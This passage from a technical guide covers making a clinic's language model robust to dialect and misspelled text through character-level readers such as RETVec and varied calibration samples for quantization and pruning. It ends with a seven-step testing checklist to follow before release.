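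The clinic's assistant mainly needs to understand its patients, and a plain answer in standard English may serve many of them well. The researchers argue that people should at least have the option of an answer in their own dialect. Either way, the clinic needs to test understanding and writing separately, because a model that answers dialect questions correctly may still write poor dialect.

### Reading characters instead of word pieces

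Another repair replaces the tokenizer, so that one wrong letter no longer turns a word into unrelated pieces. Google researchers Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this with *RETVec*, which has no vocabulary. It takes up to 16 characters of each word and writes each character's code point as 24 binary digits, giving 384 digits per word. A small network with 230,000 weights then condenses these to 256 numbers.

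In binary, the Latin a (code point 97) and the Cyrillic а (1,072) each have three ones, and one of these is in the same position in both. "Anna" and "Annа", which ends in the Cyrillic letter, therefore differ in only 4 of the 384 binary digits, but a tokenizer may cut them into entirely different tokens.

The researchers trained the small network on words from 157 languages, with up to four typing errors added to most copies, so that a word and its misspellings would get similar numbers. They then built text classifiers that differed only in the reader:

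| Reader | Accuracy, clean text | Accuracy under character attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 90.8% | 29.2% |
| SentencePiece, another tokenizer | 89.8% | 25.8% |
| RETVec | 93.7% | 51.7% |

These figures come from a small BERT that sorted news stories, and the attacks searched for character changes that would fool each classifier. A larger BERT trained on general text with RETVec averaged 79.1% on standard language tasks, compared with 79.6% for the version with a tokenizer. On Google's own spam data, a filter with RETVec caught 38% of the spam that the previous version had missed, at the same rate of false alarms, and ran 30% faster.

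The design has drawbacks for names. Dropping a letter from "Anna" gives "Ana", so training that brings misspellings closer to the original also brings these two real names closer together. The reader also ignores the last of the 17 letters in the surname Featherstonehaugh. Ochilov and colleagues' Uzbek corrector, which reads bytes, belongs to a related family of models that keep every character and can also write text. Their input is longer because every byte takes up a position.

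RETVec did not suit text generation, because a language model writes by choosing tokens from its vocabulary and RETVec has no vocabulary. The researchers tried having the model write words character by character, but the results were inconclusive.

A developer can't expect a character reader to work when added to a finished model, because the model's weights have learned from tokens. In Yang's test, feeding existing models one character at a time did not consistently narrow the dialect gap, which fits this explanation. Character readers therefore suit small classifiers trained from scratch, such as a filter that routes the clinic's messages. The retest is the same as for any new model, with extra attention to pairs of similar names such as Anna and Ana.

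### Choosing the sample text for compression

GPTQ, AWQ and Wanda use sample text to estimate how much each weight matters, so adding dialect and misspelled messages to the samples might protect the weights needed for such text. This would take little extra work, since there are usually only around a hundred samples. The published tests vary the language, subject or vocabulary of the samples, so they provide only indirect evidence about this idea.

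*Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026) gives some support for varying the sample text used in compression. The study stored two models in 4 bits, using sample text in English, in four other languages or in a mixture, and measured perplexity in ten languages. The mixtures gave the largest overall improvements. With AWQ, Llama 3.1's average perplexity was 14.88 with English samples and 14.64 with mixed ones. GPTQ was more sensitive to the choice of sample text, and its perplexity fell by as much as 3.52 points.

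The effect on accuracy was much smaller. On a knowledge test in five languages, the GPTQ version scored 48.9% with English samples and 50.5% with a mixture, a difference not much larger than the standard error of each score. Using only Swahili samples lowered the score to 44.3%, but gave the best result on a different test of whether one sentence follows from another.

He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, found the same trade-off between subjects. When Llama-3 was compressed with GPTQ using samples from Wikipedia, it scored 31.2% on mathematics and 34.8% on programming. With mathematics problems as samples, it scored 36.9% and 32.2%. With Japanese samples, its mathematics score fell to 16.7%. Replacing all the standard text with dialect could therefore make the model noticeably worse for everyone else.

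Matching the samples to the users may not be the best way to help them. Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Matters*, found that models often did better on Spanish questions after compression with Chinese samples than with Spanish ones. They recommend building a varied set by repeatedly adding the text that contributes the most new vocabulary. On Llama 3.1, this beat random selection in 24 of 33 comparisons, with an average gain of 0.6 to 0.9 points depending on the compression method. The rule would probably favour messages with unusual spellings, although they didn't test that. The rule also tends to pick longer texts, which may explain some of the gain. With all samples cut to 64 tokens, it did 2.9 points worse than a slower selection method under Wanda, but 2.6 points better under AWQ.

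The choice of calibration samples, the text used to decide which parts of a model to remove, probably matters more when compression is heavy. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (Salim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose layers contain many sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process each token. Removing about a quarter of the experts gave the best scores, and removing half roughly matched the full model. At moderate levels of removal, English samples worked well for all seven languages tested, including Arabic and Japanese. Beyond that, scores fell faster when the samples and the test were in different languages.

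Noisy samples may do less harm than a developer would expect. *NIRVANA* (2025) reports that a model's performance after pruning may not depend mainly on how coherent the sample text seems to a person. This is weak evidence about typing errors, but it gives no reason to exclude samples that contain them.

The evidence favours mixing some varied text into the samples, though it suggests that the gain at 4 bits will be small. A developer can test this by compressing the same model twice, once with 128 standard texts and once with a quarter of those texts replaced by dialect writing and messages with real typing errors. Both sets should have the same number of tokens, and neither may contain any test items. If the extra loss on dialect falls while the standard score holds, the mixture is worth keeping. This test adapts to text an experiment that Ginjala and colleagues proposed for Whisper.

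### A checklist before release

1. Set the limits before seeing any results: the largest acceptable extra loss for each kind of text, and the highest acceptable rates of false merges and false splits.
2. Put aside test items that nobody will use for training, for compression samples, for fitting a temperature or for writing the text cleaner's rules.
3. Freeze the whole system, including the weights, tokenizer, text cleaner, Unicode data, instructions and the program that runs the model. Calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if a file changes, for each part.
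4. Run the full and compressed models on the standard, dialect, misspelled and name items, and restart and repeat the runs to measure the noise floor.
5. Report scores and flip rates for each group as well as the average. Check that genuine names in other scripts come through unchanged, and compare copied names with the original strings.
6. If a result breaks a limit, make one repair at a time and return to step 3. The repaired system has to pass every test again, because a repair for one group can cost another.
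7. Ship the exact system that passed, and compare its checksums with the installed files. A copy with different rounding, a different file format or a new text cleaner is a different system and needs its own test, even if its label is the same.
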